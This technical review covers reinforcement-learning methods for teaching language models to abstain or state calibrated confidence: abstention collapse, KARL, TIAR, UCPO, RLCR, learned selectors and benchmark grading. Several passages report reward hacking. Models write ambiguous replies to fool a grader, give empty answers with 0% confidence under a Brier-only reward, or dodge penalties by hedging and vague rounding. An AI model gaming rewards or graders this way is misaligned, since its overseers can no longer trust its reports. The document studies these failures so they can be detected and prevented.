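KARL did not end up refusing everything at any of the three batch sizes. On this test, it beats the three-valued reward when L is 1 but not when L is 3. With Qwen2.5 7B, the three-valued reward does better on the same test even when L is 1, scoring 6.8 points to KARL's 2.1. KARL scores higher for both models on the researchers' main measure, a reliability score from earlier work that penalizes abstaining more heavily.

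KARL doesn't let a designer choose the threshold. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers, each correct with probability p. Another answer earns 1 with probability p, while an abstention earns 1 only if all seven answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. Both earn −1 otherwise. Abstaining is better when (1 − p)⁷ > p, so the threshold is about 0.20. It is 0.32 for groups of four and 0.13 for groups of sixteen. In the experiments, abstention did fall from 56.8% to 40.6% when the group size rose from four to eight, but it didn't fall further with sixteen.

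The threshold also moves as the model abstains more. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a response's reward depends on the rest of the group, subtracting the group's average changes what training optimizes. GRPO then also favours responses that lower the rewards of the others. A right answer does this in KARL by changing the reward for every abstention in its group from 1 to −1. If seven responses abstain, an eighth that answers has a positive expected advantage whenever p is above 0.5, even though answering could never get it a higher reward than abstaining. This may help KARL avoid collapse, but the paper's experiments tested rewards for diverse answers, not for abstaining.

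### Does TIAR keep the chosen threshold?

*TIAR* also uses the success rate within the group, but keeps the ordinary three-valued reward. After GRPO calculates the advantages, *TIAR* adds 1 − 2q to the advantage of each abstention, where q is the share of the group's answers that are right. The researchers first tried adding this term to the reward itself. That raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the signal from the few right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

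TIAR's term leaves the threshold at 0.5 when the penalty is 1, but with other penalties it can work against the ordinary advantage. For example, suppose the penalty is 3 and a group has four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. Two-thirds of the answers are right, which is below the intended threshold of 0.75, so answering loses a third of a point on average.

| | Advantage of abstaining |
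|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +0.15 |
| With TIAR's term, 1 − 2q | −0.18 |
| With a term adjusted for the penalty, L − (1 + L)q | +0.49 |

TIAR's published formula therefore pushes the model to answer a question it should skip. Like TIAR's term, the third row is the loss avoided by abstaining minus the gain given up, but it uses the actual penalty, L, instead of 1. It changes sign at L/(1 + L), so it would keep the chosen threshold. It would still need testing, because larger penalties also make the added term larger.

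There is little evidence that TIAR prevents collapse. Its main comparison used a single 20-step run of each method, and the run with the ordinary three-valued reward didn't collapse either. TIAR had the higher abstention score on 17 of 31 sets of questions, about what chance would produce if the methods were equally good. On hard questions, TIAR strengthens the push to abstain, which is how collapse begins, and it adds nothing once every response in a group is an abstention.

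### Changing the questions or the calculation

Collapse depends on how hard the questions are on average, so a developer can counter it by adding easier ones. With the accuracies in Che and colleagues' experiment, about 82% of the questions would have to be easy, instead of 20%, for answering everything to break even. With a penalty of 1, about 38% would be enough. The best evidence for this remedy comes from the control runs, where removing the reward on hard questions was enough to prevent collapse. But a model also needs hard questions to learn when to abstain. When Gao, Huang and colleagues trained a model with KARL on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

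Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the penalty but doesn't prevent collapse. Che and colleagues' 1.5B and 7B runs used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLOO also came to abstain on every training question in one setting. The paper's own method, GRACEFULRL, ended with 21% correct answers and 58% abstentions.

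Some training software discards groups in which every response earns the same reward and samples new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't help, because the reward still pushes the model just as far towards abstaining per response generated. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, weakens along with the anchor. Reversing the KL divergence should work better, since it then grows without limit as the chance of answering approaches 0, but Che and colleagues show this only in theory.

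UCPO, by Zeng and colleagues, changes the calculation more thoroughly. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other and sets the advantage of abstaining separately, raising it when wrong answers are common and lowering it when abstentions are common. With UCPO, Llama abstained on 39% of the mathematics test problems instead of nearly all of them. But only about 28% of its remaining answers were right, so answering beats abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.4. Like KARL, UCPO gives the designer no direct way to set a threshold.

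As a fix, Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and state a probability during training, and applying the threshold only afterwards.

### What to watch during training

Before training, a developer can compare the model's accuracy on the training questions with the threshold. If the accuracy is lower, the run is at risk, and the following measurements can show trouble early:

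- The abstention rate on questions that the model nearly always got right before training. An overall rate can hide a collapse, since abstaining on many hard questions is what the developer wants. In the 1.5B runs, ten steps were enough, so checks every few hundred steps would have come too late.
- Average reward together with coverage. If the reward rises towards 0 from below while coverage falls, the model may simply be giving up.
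- The number of answers per group. Below about one, GRPO no longer applies the chosen penalty. If the chance of answering is 0.001, more than 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions and teach the model nothing.
- The share of groups without any abstentions. If it approaches 100%, the penalty has stopped teaching the model to abstain. In one version of KARL, the first half of training used only accuracy-only grading. Abstention fell to zero and never returned in the second half.
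- Accuracy when the model has to answer. If it stays high while coverage falls, the model still has the knowledge and has only stopped using it.
- The sizes of the reward gradient and the KL gradient, measured separately on a fixed set of questions. If both approach 0 while coverage is low, waiting is unlikely to help soon. A small KL divergence is not reassuring by itself, because total abstention may add only about 2 to it.
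- A sample of the responses themselves. When Gao, Huang and colleagues let a language model decide whether each response was right, wrong or an abstention, the trained model began to write ambiguous replies that could pass as either an answer or an admission of doubt. They switched to detecting abstentions by fixed phrases and sent only the remaining responses to the grader.

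## Rewarding a stated probability and deciding afterwards

A developer can make the model answer every question and state a probability, c, that its answer is right. Software then withholds the answer unless c is above the threshold t, as in RiskEval and Moon's study, but here the developer also trains the model to state a more accurate probability. The model no longer chooses whether to abstain, which is the choice that leads to abstention collapse.

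### Certainty marks in exams

Exam researchers had the same idea in the 1960s. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued in 1965 that "partial knowledge exists" and that detecting it is "necessary and feasible". *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (Leclercq and Poumay, 2004) starts from this argument. In 1966, Shuford, Albert and Massengill described scoring systems under which students maximise their expected score only by reporting their honest probabilities.

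Full probabilities are cumbersome in an exam, so University College London used a simpler version called certainty-based marking. Students give an answer and choose one of three certainty levels, which set the marks at stake. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, gives the scale:

| Certainty level | Right | Wrong | Expected mark | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
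| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | below 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | between 2/3 and 4/5 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | above 4/5 |

Levels 1 and 2 have the same expected mark when p = 4p − 2, which gives p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 have the same expected mark when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which gives p = 4/5. The penalty formula, L/(1 + L), gives the same thresholds. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so L is 2 and the threshold is 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses four if it is wrong, so L is 4 and the threshold is 4/5.

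Gardner-Medwin analysed 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. Most students were well calibrated, meaning that their success rate at each confidence level fell within the range where that level gave the highest expected score. He raised the other students' scores by an average of 1.2% to correct for their miscalibration. The correction exceeded 2% for underconfidence on 18% of papers and for overconfidence on only 3.1%.

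The certainty levels also helped to measure knowledge. The number of right answers on one half of an exam had a correlation of 0.814 with the number on the other half. The certainty-based score predicted that number slightly better, with a correlation of 0.829. However, that score includes the corrections for poor calibration, and the students had practised with detailed feedback.

Students without such practice do worse. In a Belgian study that Leclercq and Poumay describe, 3,905 students entering university answered 45 vocabulary questions and chose one of six degrees of certainty for each answer. The success rates below are calculated from the published distribution.

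| Stated certainty | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 33% | 36% | 44% | 50% | 63% | 76% |

The students' certainty ratings were informative, but they varied much more than the students' accuracy did. If someone accepted only the answers marked 80% or 100% certain, about 70% of them would be right. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, tried the London approach on 89 Slovenian medical students, only one of whom already knew it. On a voluntary 20-question revision test, only 60% gained marks from their certainty ratings. Most considered the method fair, though some disliked that a classmate with fewer right answers could get a higher grade.

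Leclercq and Poumay also saw students exploit a complicated marking scheme with 12 values. Some stated 60% for every answer because they thought it would earn the most marks for the least risk. A training reward doesn't have to be easy to understand, but it can't leave a shortcut like this, because the model would probably learn to use it.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is (c − y)², and lower is better. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

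p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c = p. Stating the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.7, for example, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1.

Squaring the difference is essential. With the plain distance between c and y, the expected score would be p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, a straight line in c, so the model would do best by stating 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below. It would therefore learn to sound certain about everything.

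### Averaging over every threshold

The Brier score is closely related to the penalties in earlier sections. Take the scale on which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, and suppose the software shows the answer whenever c is above t. An answer with a stated probability of c then counts at every threshold from 0 to c and earns nothing at higher ones. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average reward is

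∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2.

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and correctness minus the Brier score is

y − (c − y)² = 2cy − c².

Correctness minus the Brier score is exactly twice the average reward. With c = 0.8, the average reward is 0.48 for a right answer and −0.32 for a wrong one, while correctness minus the Brier score is 0.96 or −0.64. A developer who trains on correctness minus the Brier score therefore trains for every threshold at once, although the model is never given one.

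Wu, Liu and colleagues derive their reward this way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They also show that the thresholds don't have to be equally likely. As long as every threshold gets some weight, stating the true probability is the only best choice. Schervish proved the general result in 1989 that proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events are weighted averages of threshold rules like these. Certainty-based marking puts all its weight on thresholds of 0, 2/3 and 4/5, so a student gains nothing by distinguishing a probability of 0.85 from one of 0.95.

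### RLCR

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward equal to correctness minus the Brier score, a method they call "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards" (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong and then states the probability that its answer is right. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, an answer given a probability of 100% earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while an answer given 0% earns 0 either way.

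They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten bands by stated probability.

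| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The accuracy-only model was right 63% of the time but stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, so its calibration error was 0.37. RLCR removed almost all of that error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's calibration error was still 0.21, which is large for anyone setting a threshold for abstaining.

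Training on mathematics gave a similar result. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.10, and the accuracy-only reward reached 72.9% with a calibration error of 0.26. The separate classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first model was right, also had a calibration error of 0.10, but it was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is commonly measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is given a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On mathematics, the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67.

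For deciding which answers to withhold, AUROC matters more than calibration error, because a model that always states its average accuracy is well calibrated, but its stated probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, such a model would have a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235, and RLCR's score of 0.21 is only slightly better. With two other starting models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the Brier scores on HotpotQA were 0.24 and 0.28, no better than always stating the model's average accuracy. Much of the improvement on HotpotQA therefore comes from stating lower probabilities overall. RLCR was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the six other datasets, where Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.62 with the accuracy-only reward.

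Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a three-valued reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model trained on this reward matched RLCR's accuracy of 62.1%, but its calibration error was 0.31. The comparison gives little evidence about which model abstains better, because the researchers told the three-valued model never to abstain and asked it for a probability, which it had not been trained to give.

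### Why correctness needs its own reward

The Brier score alone would be a dangerous reward, because a model can get a perfect score of 0 by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a 0% probability of being correct. If the model instead tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.3. Whenever p is below 0.5, making the answer slightly less likely to be correct improves the expected score.

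Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier score alone. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers and state a probability of 0%, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the probability, leaving the answer out of the update, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08.

Adding a reward for correctness fixes the incentive if its weight is large enough. With a weight of α, the expected reward for an honest model is αp − p(1 − p):

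| Probability of being right (p) | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

RLCR uses α = 1. The reward then rises with p everywhere, but very slowly when p is near 0. A model that states 0% earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to improve its answer unless it also raises its stated probability. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α above 1, and used 2 in their experiments. A right answer with a stated probability of 0 then earns 1 point. This extra point is equivalent to adding accuracy-only grading. It encourages guessing, but that does no harm here because the software can still withhold the guess.

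RLCR didn't collapse with a weight of 1, so the larger weight is a precaution. The choice of scoring rule matters more. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes confident mistakes without limit, and no finite weight on correctness can fully offset this. With a weight of 1 under this score, an honest attempt beats a deliberate failure only when p is above about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested this by having the model predict random draws from five options. Under the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer and stated 0% almost every time, whereas under the Brier score it kept trying and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't collapse and got 59.5% right.

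### Training where the penalty had failed

Che and colleagues tested this design on the question mix that had made their penalty-trained models refuse nearly every question. In three runs of the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

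A small linear add-on read these probabilities from the model's activations after the question, so the model didn't write them in words. At the start of training, the add-on let through fewer than half of the easy questions, although the 1.5B model could answer more than 90% of them. The rise in coverage therefore partly reflects a better add-on. The results show that this training can avoid collapse under conditions that otherwise cause it, but not that a model's written probabilities would improve as much.

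The researchers also warn against concentrating the reward on the thresholds a product will use. In a simulation, they made the Brier reward flat for all probabilities below a threshold t, since the software would withhold those answers anyway. The stated probabilities drifted down to t and stayed there because the flat part of the reward gave no signal to correct them. A designer should keep rewarding accurate probabilities below t, even if users will never see those answers.

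### Wu and colleagues' three methods

Wu and colleagues compared three ways to train Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. They first put a random threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model under the matching penalty. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0. Mohamadi and colleagues' single model for several penalties had a similar problem.

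In the second method, the model stated a probability that its answer was correct, and the reward was correctness minus the Brier score. The third method used the critic, a second network that PPO already trains to predict the reward. The critic's prediction at the end of an answer can serve as the probability, so the model doesn't have to write one. The table shows results on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions very unlike anything in the training data.

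| | AIME: accuracy | AIME: calibration error | AIME: AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 0.45 | 0.84 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy-only reward | 60.8% | 0.30 | 0.89 | – | – | – |
| Stated probability | 62.1% | 0.08 | 0.95 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Critic's prediction | 62.7% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 |

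Both methods worked very well on mathematics. An AUROC of 0.95 means the model almost always gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. The contest has few problems, though, so this figure is uncertain.

Wu and colleagues conclude from SimpleQA that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. Their figures support this for ranking answers but hardly for setting a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the trained model made the right decision on only 54% of questions, either by showing a right answer or by withholding a wrong one. Only 5.8% of its answers were right, so it must have shown wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. If it had always abstained, it would have made the right decision on about 94% of them.

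They also extended the method to individual steps of a solution, so that software could highlight doubtful steps and leave the rest visible. They had labels only for the final answer, so they had to combine the steps' probabilities into one. Multiplying them allows a model to be overconfident about each step, since ten steps at 80% give an overall probability of 11%. Using the lowest probability instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. This worked better for individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

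### A separate model to choose the answers

The probability can come from a separately trained selector instead of the model that writes the answer. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a penalty against a learned answer selector, both based on Qwen3-14B. They had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained a small set of added parameters to predict from the question and answer whether each of the 8,000 answers was right. They calibrated the predictions on 500 other questions. The original model writes every answer, and software shows those with a predicted probability above the threshold.

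The simplest alternative was a filter like Moon's, based on the original model's own check of its answer and calibrated on the same 500 questions. The four reinforcement learning versions differed in group size, whether the model trained on each question under one threshold or three, and whether the reward used the stated threshold. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Scores are per 100 questions, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

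| | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 |
| Trained, groups of four, one threshold | −0.9 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.8 |
| Trained, groups of eight, one threshold | −0.1 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained, groups of eight, three thresholds | 0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 |
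| Same, but reward fixed at 0.75 | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 |
| Calibrated filter | 2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, averaged across thresholds, the selector answered about 50% more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The kind of improvement depended on the threshold. At 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At 0.85, the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with an error rate of 11.3%, below the 15% that this threshold allows.

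The improvement came from learning to judge answers. Using the same 8,000 labels only to readjust the original model's scores did no better than the filter, while the selector raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

The researchers found no consistent gain from larger groups or from practice under three thresholds, just as they had found none from matching the reward to the stated threshold. Each difference changed sign between training runs. The selector had about four times as many training questions as reinforcement learning, but it still took less time to train. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours on one machine, while the three selector runs took under two hours, plus about two more to prepare the answers. This favours the selector for a developer with little computing power.

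On NQ-Open, which draws on Natural Questions, every method scored lower than always abstaining would have. The selector again ranked answers better than the filter, but it had been calibrated on TriviaQA, and at a threshold of 0.85 only 66% of the answers it showed were right.

The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a listed one, and a review of 150 responses found 40 that it had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting them left the selector's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged and raised its score on NQ-Open to −0.4 (95% interval −1.5 to 0.6). The selector may therefore be about as good as always abstaining on NQ-Open, but that is still not a reason to use it there.

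### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

A more basic objection is that a model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told about the next step. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

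Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average, and the gap was about as large in models that reason before answering. For the four models that don't reason first, Kumaran also looked at the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. That probability predicted the later choice and correctness about equally well, and it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

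Part of the gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness would appear even if stated confidence were a genuine estimate of the chance of being right. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, its choices are easy to predict from that confidence, but an answer with an 80% chance of being right is still wrong one time in five. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, activations recorded just after the answer predicted the later choice to abstain or not with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

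This is strong evidence against trusting an ordinary model's stated confidence without checking it. It is weaker evidence against trusting a model trained with a proper scoring rule, because that reward depends on how each stated probability compares with the facts, and Kumaran tested no such models. Wu and colleagues' results on mathematics show that stated probabilities can become very good at identifying right answers. But if training mostly teaches a model to state lower numbers, as on HotpotQA, those numbers may still reflect the old signal. A developer should therefore check the trained probabilities against answers marked right or wrong, because their agreement with the model's willingness to answer is poor evidence that they are accurate.

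### When to use a stated probability

A stated probability is most useful when the threshold varies, because a developer can change the threshold without retraining, whereas a three-valued reward fixes it during training. Rewarding a stated probability is also safer when the training questions are hard enough to risk abstention collapse, and it keeps the model practising hard questions that it might otherwise learn to skip. Damani and colleagues also used the stated probabilities to get more right answers, by sampling several responses and weighting each one's vote by its probability.

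The main overhead during use is longer responses. On HotpotQA, RLCR's responses averaged 249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 92 for the accuracy-only model. Leaving out the written analysis cut this to 113 tokens, but calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A selector instead requires a second pass over every answer. Both approaches use computing time on answers that the system then withholds, and a developer has to keep those answers from reaching users by another route, such as a visible reasoning log.

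The threshold also needs checking whenever the questions change. A three-valued reward doesn't avoid this problem, since TruthRL's Llama model still answered too many of the hardest questions. But if the model states a probability, a developer can rescale the probabilities using a few hundred graded answers, without retraining the model. This helps only if the model already gives its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, because rescaling doesn't change their order.

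A three-valued reward is simpler when one threshold works for every use and the model starts out accurate enough to avoid collapse. It also suits a model that other people will run without the developer's software, since the decision to abstain is part of the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes a similar objection to RLCR, which needs an outside rule to turn its probabilities into decisions. The paper proposes training the model itself to apply a threshold given in the prompt, the task at which Wu and colleagues' first method failed.

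A model that abstains in its own words can also explain what is missing, as Abstain-R1 learned to do, while software that withholds an answer can only replace it with a stock phrase. A developer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by giving the model the withheld answer's written analysis and asking it to explain its doubts, but would need to test that the explanation doesn't reveal the answer.

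## Checking that a model abstains when it should

A model can abstain much more after training and still abstain on the wrong questions. To check for this, a developer has to compare the model with simple alternatives, such as never answering, on questions that were not used to train or calibrate it.

### A test in six steps

1. Choose several thresholds, including some that the model didn't see in training. Besides the two unseen thresholds in their main tests, Terven and colleagues tried 0.95 on a smaller set, above anything the model had trained on. Add a threshold of 0, at which the model has to answer everything.
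2. Ask the same questions at every threshold and change nothing else in the prompt.
3. Mark each reply as right, wrong or abstained. Decide beforehand what to do with broken replies. Terven and colleagues count an empty or cut-off reply as an error, so a model can't escape the penalty by failing to finish.
4. At each threshold, calculate coverage, the error rate among answers and the average score per question, which researchers call utility. With R right answers and W wrong ones on N questions, utility is (R − LW)/N.
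5. Compare utility with the scores for always abstaining, which is 0, and always answering, which comes from marking the threshold-0 replies under each penalty.
6. Apply Moon's consistency checks: coverage should never rise with the threshold, and the model should never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold.

A model trained with one fixed penalty needs testing only at that penalty, and step 6 doesn't apply to it.

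Passing step 6 proves little by itself, since a model that abstains on everything passes. Moon therefore also examined which questions the models declined. For each of the twelve small versions, Moon compared the questions the model declined with the same number of questions whose answers it rated least likely to be true. The models withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by declining those lowest-rated questions (95% interval 1 to 12).

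### Few wrong answers and a negative score

Suppose a developer tests a newly trained model on 1,000 questions. When it has to answer all of them, it gets 450 right and 550 wrong. When it can abstain, it gives these results:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 260 | 140 | 165 |
| Wrong | 140 | 60 | 55 |
| Abstained | 600 | 800 | 780 |
| Coverage | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Error rate among answers | 35% | 30% | 25% |
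| Score per 100 questions | 12 | −4 | −33 |
| Score for always answering | −10 | −120 | −450 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the developer could truthfully report that wrong answers had fallen from 55% of questions to 6%. But only 70% of the answers the model gives are right, and it needs 75% to break even, so it would score better by never answering. At 0.9 it falls further short of breaking even, even though its error rate is lower.

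Coverage also rises by 20 questions between 0.75 and 0.9, so the model must have answered at least 20 questions at the higher threshold that it declined at the lower one. The number could be much larger, because newly declined questions would offset newly answered ones in the total. To find it, the developer has to compare the replies question by question.

The score of −4 has a 95% interval from about −9 to 1, so 1,000 questions aren't quite enough to show that this model scores worse than one that never answers. The score of −33 has a wider interval, from about −46 to −20, because each wrong answer there subtracts nine points. Halving an interval takes four times as many questions. Testing two models on the same questions also usually narrows the interval around the difference between their scores. Terven and colleagues compared models this way and also allowed for variation between training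 runs.

### Graders that reject right answers

Graders that reject right answers distort tests as well as training, and a few such errors can turn a positive score negative. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that is right on 80% of its answers should score above 0, but if the grader rejects one in ten of those right answers, the model appears to be right on only 72% and scores below 0. With a threshold of 0.9, even a model that is never wrong scores below 0 if the grader rejects more than one in ten of its answers.

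Software that looks for a match in a list of accepted answers is especially prone to this. Moon checked three graders against labels for 240 randomly chosen replies. Two language-model graders agreed with the labels 97% and 95% of the time, and the matching software agreed 84% of the time. In a further 60 cases where the main grader and the software disagreed, the software was right 10% of the time. Switching to the software also changed the conclusion on two of Moon's hypotheses about whether models abstain in line with their confidence.

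A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording can teach a model to abstain needlessly. A developer can check for this by taking questions the model could answer before training and comparing how often it now abstains when the answer is a date or number with how often it abstains when the answer is a name or description, which people can word in more ways.

Language-model graders also have weaknesses, some of which come from their instructions. In the prompt that Jackson and colleagues published for AA-Omniscience, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28. The prompt also accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference is 1.73. These flaws hardly affect a benchmark, but a model in training produces many thousands of graded replies and could learn to exploit them.

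### Hedged answers

Another example in that prompt asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The reply says that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader still has to count the reply as an abstention, which scores 0.

This rule stops a model from gaining by hedging, but it also removes the penalty for wrong guesses in a hedged reply. The same reply with two wrong names would also earn 0, and a reader might still act on one of them. A model trained under this rule could keep all its doubtful guesses and put "I don't know" in front of them.

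Crediting a hedged reply whenever it contains the right name does more damage. The reply then scores 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the effective penalty for a wrong guess is 0 and the model should include a guess in every reply. It can also raise its chance of scoring 1 by listing several candidates.

A model can also avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by being vague. AA-Omniscience gives 0 to an answer that is accurate but not detailed enough, such as 25 when the reference is 24.8. A model that is unsure of its exact figure can therefore round it and score 0 instead of a likely −1. Users may prefer the rounded figure, but a developer should count partial answers separately from abstentions to see whether they become more common during training.

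The method used to identify abstentions can change a model's score substantially. Moon scored OLMo 3 7B twice at a threshold of 0.75, once with a grader that read the whole reply and once by looking for an admission of ignorance in the first sentence. The scores differed by 0.31 points per question, and 0.27 of that came from how each method identified abstentions. Terven and colleagues avoid most of the ambiguity by requiring the model to abstain with exactly "IDK".

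### New questions and new wording

Calibration on one set of questions can fail on another, as it did for the learned selector on NQ-Open. Suppose answers that the software rates at 0.8 are right 80% of the time on the calibration set but only 60% of the time on new questions. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, these answers gain an average of 0.2 points each on the calibration set and lose an average of 0.6 each on the new questions.

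Training can make this worse. A model can learn to recognise the style of a question set and how often it is usually right on such questions. If it states that average as its confidence, its calibration error stays low until its success rate on questions of that style changes. The remedy is to test on at least one set from another source, without refitting anything, and to report that set's results separately. An average over both sets would have hidden the selector's loss on NQ-Open behind its gain on TriviaQA.

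The test should also vary the prompt's wording, since adding one line about abstaining affected Moon's models far more than any threshold did. A model trained with a single prompt may learn to abstain in response to a phrase in that prompt. The test should therefore include paraphrases, instructions like those customers write, and prompts with no instruction.

Some instructions can also make a model less honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. An abstention test with a neutral prompt can't detect this.

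### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is the best-known current benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues built it with an automated agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, that wrote questions from authoritative and mostly recent sources. The agent revised or dropped ambiguous questions, and the researchers tested the rest on models from many laboratories to keep the set difficult. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Each has a short, exact answer, and models answer without web search or other tools.

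The prompt gives the topic and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty. A second model then grades the reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c correct and i incorrect answers out of N questions, the index is

100 × (c − i)/N.

A right answer therefore earns 1, a wrong one −1 and anything else 0, so the threshold is 0.5.

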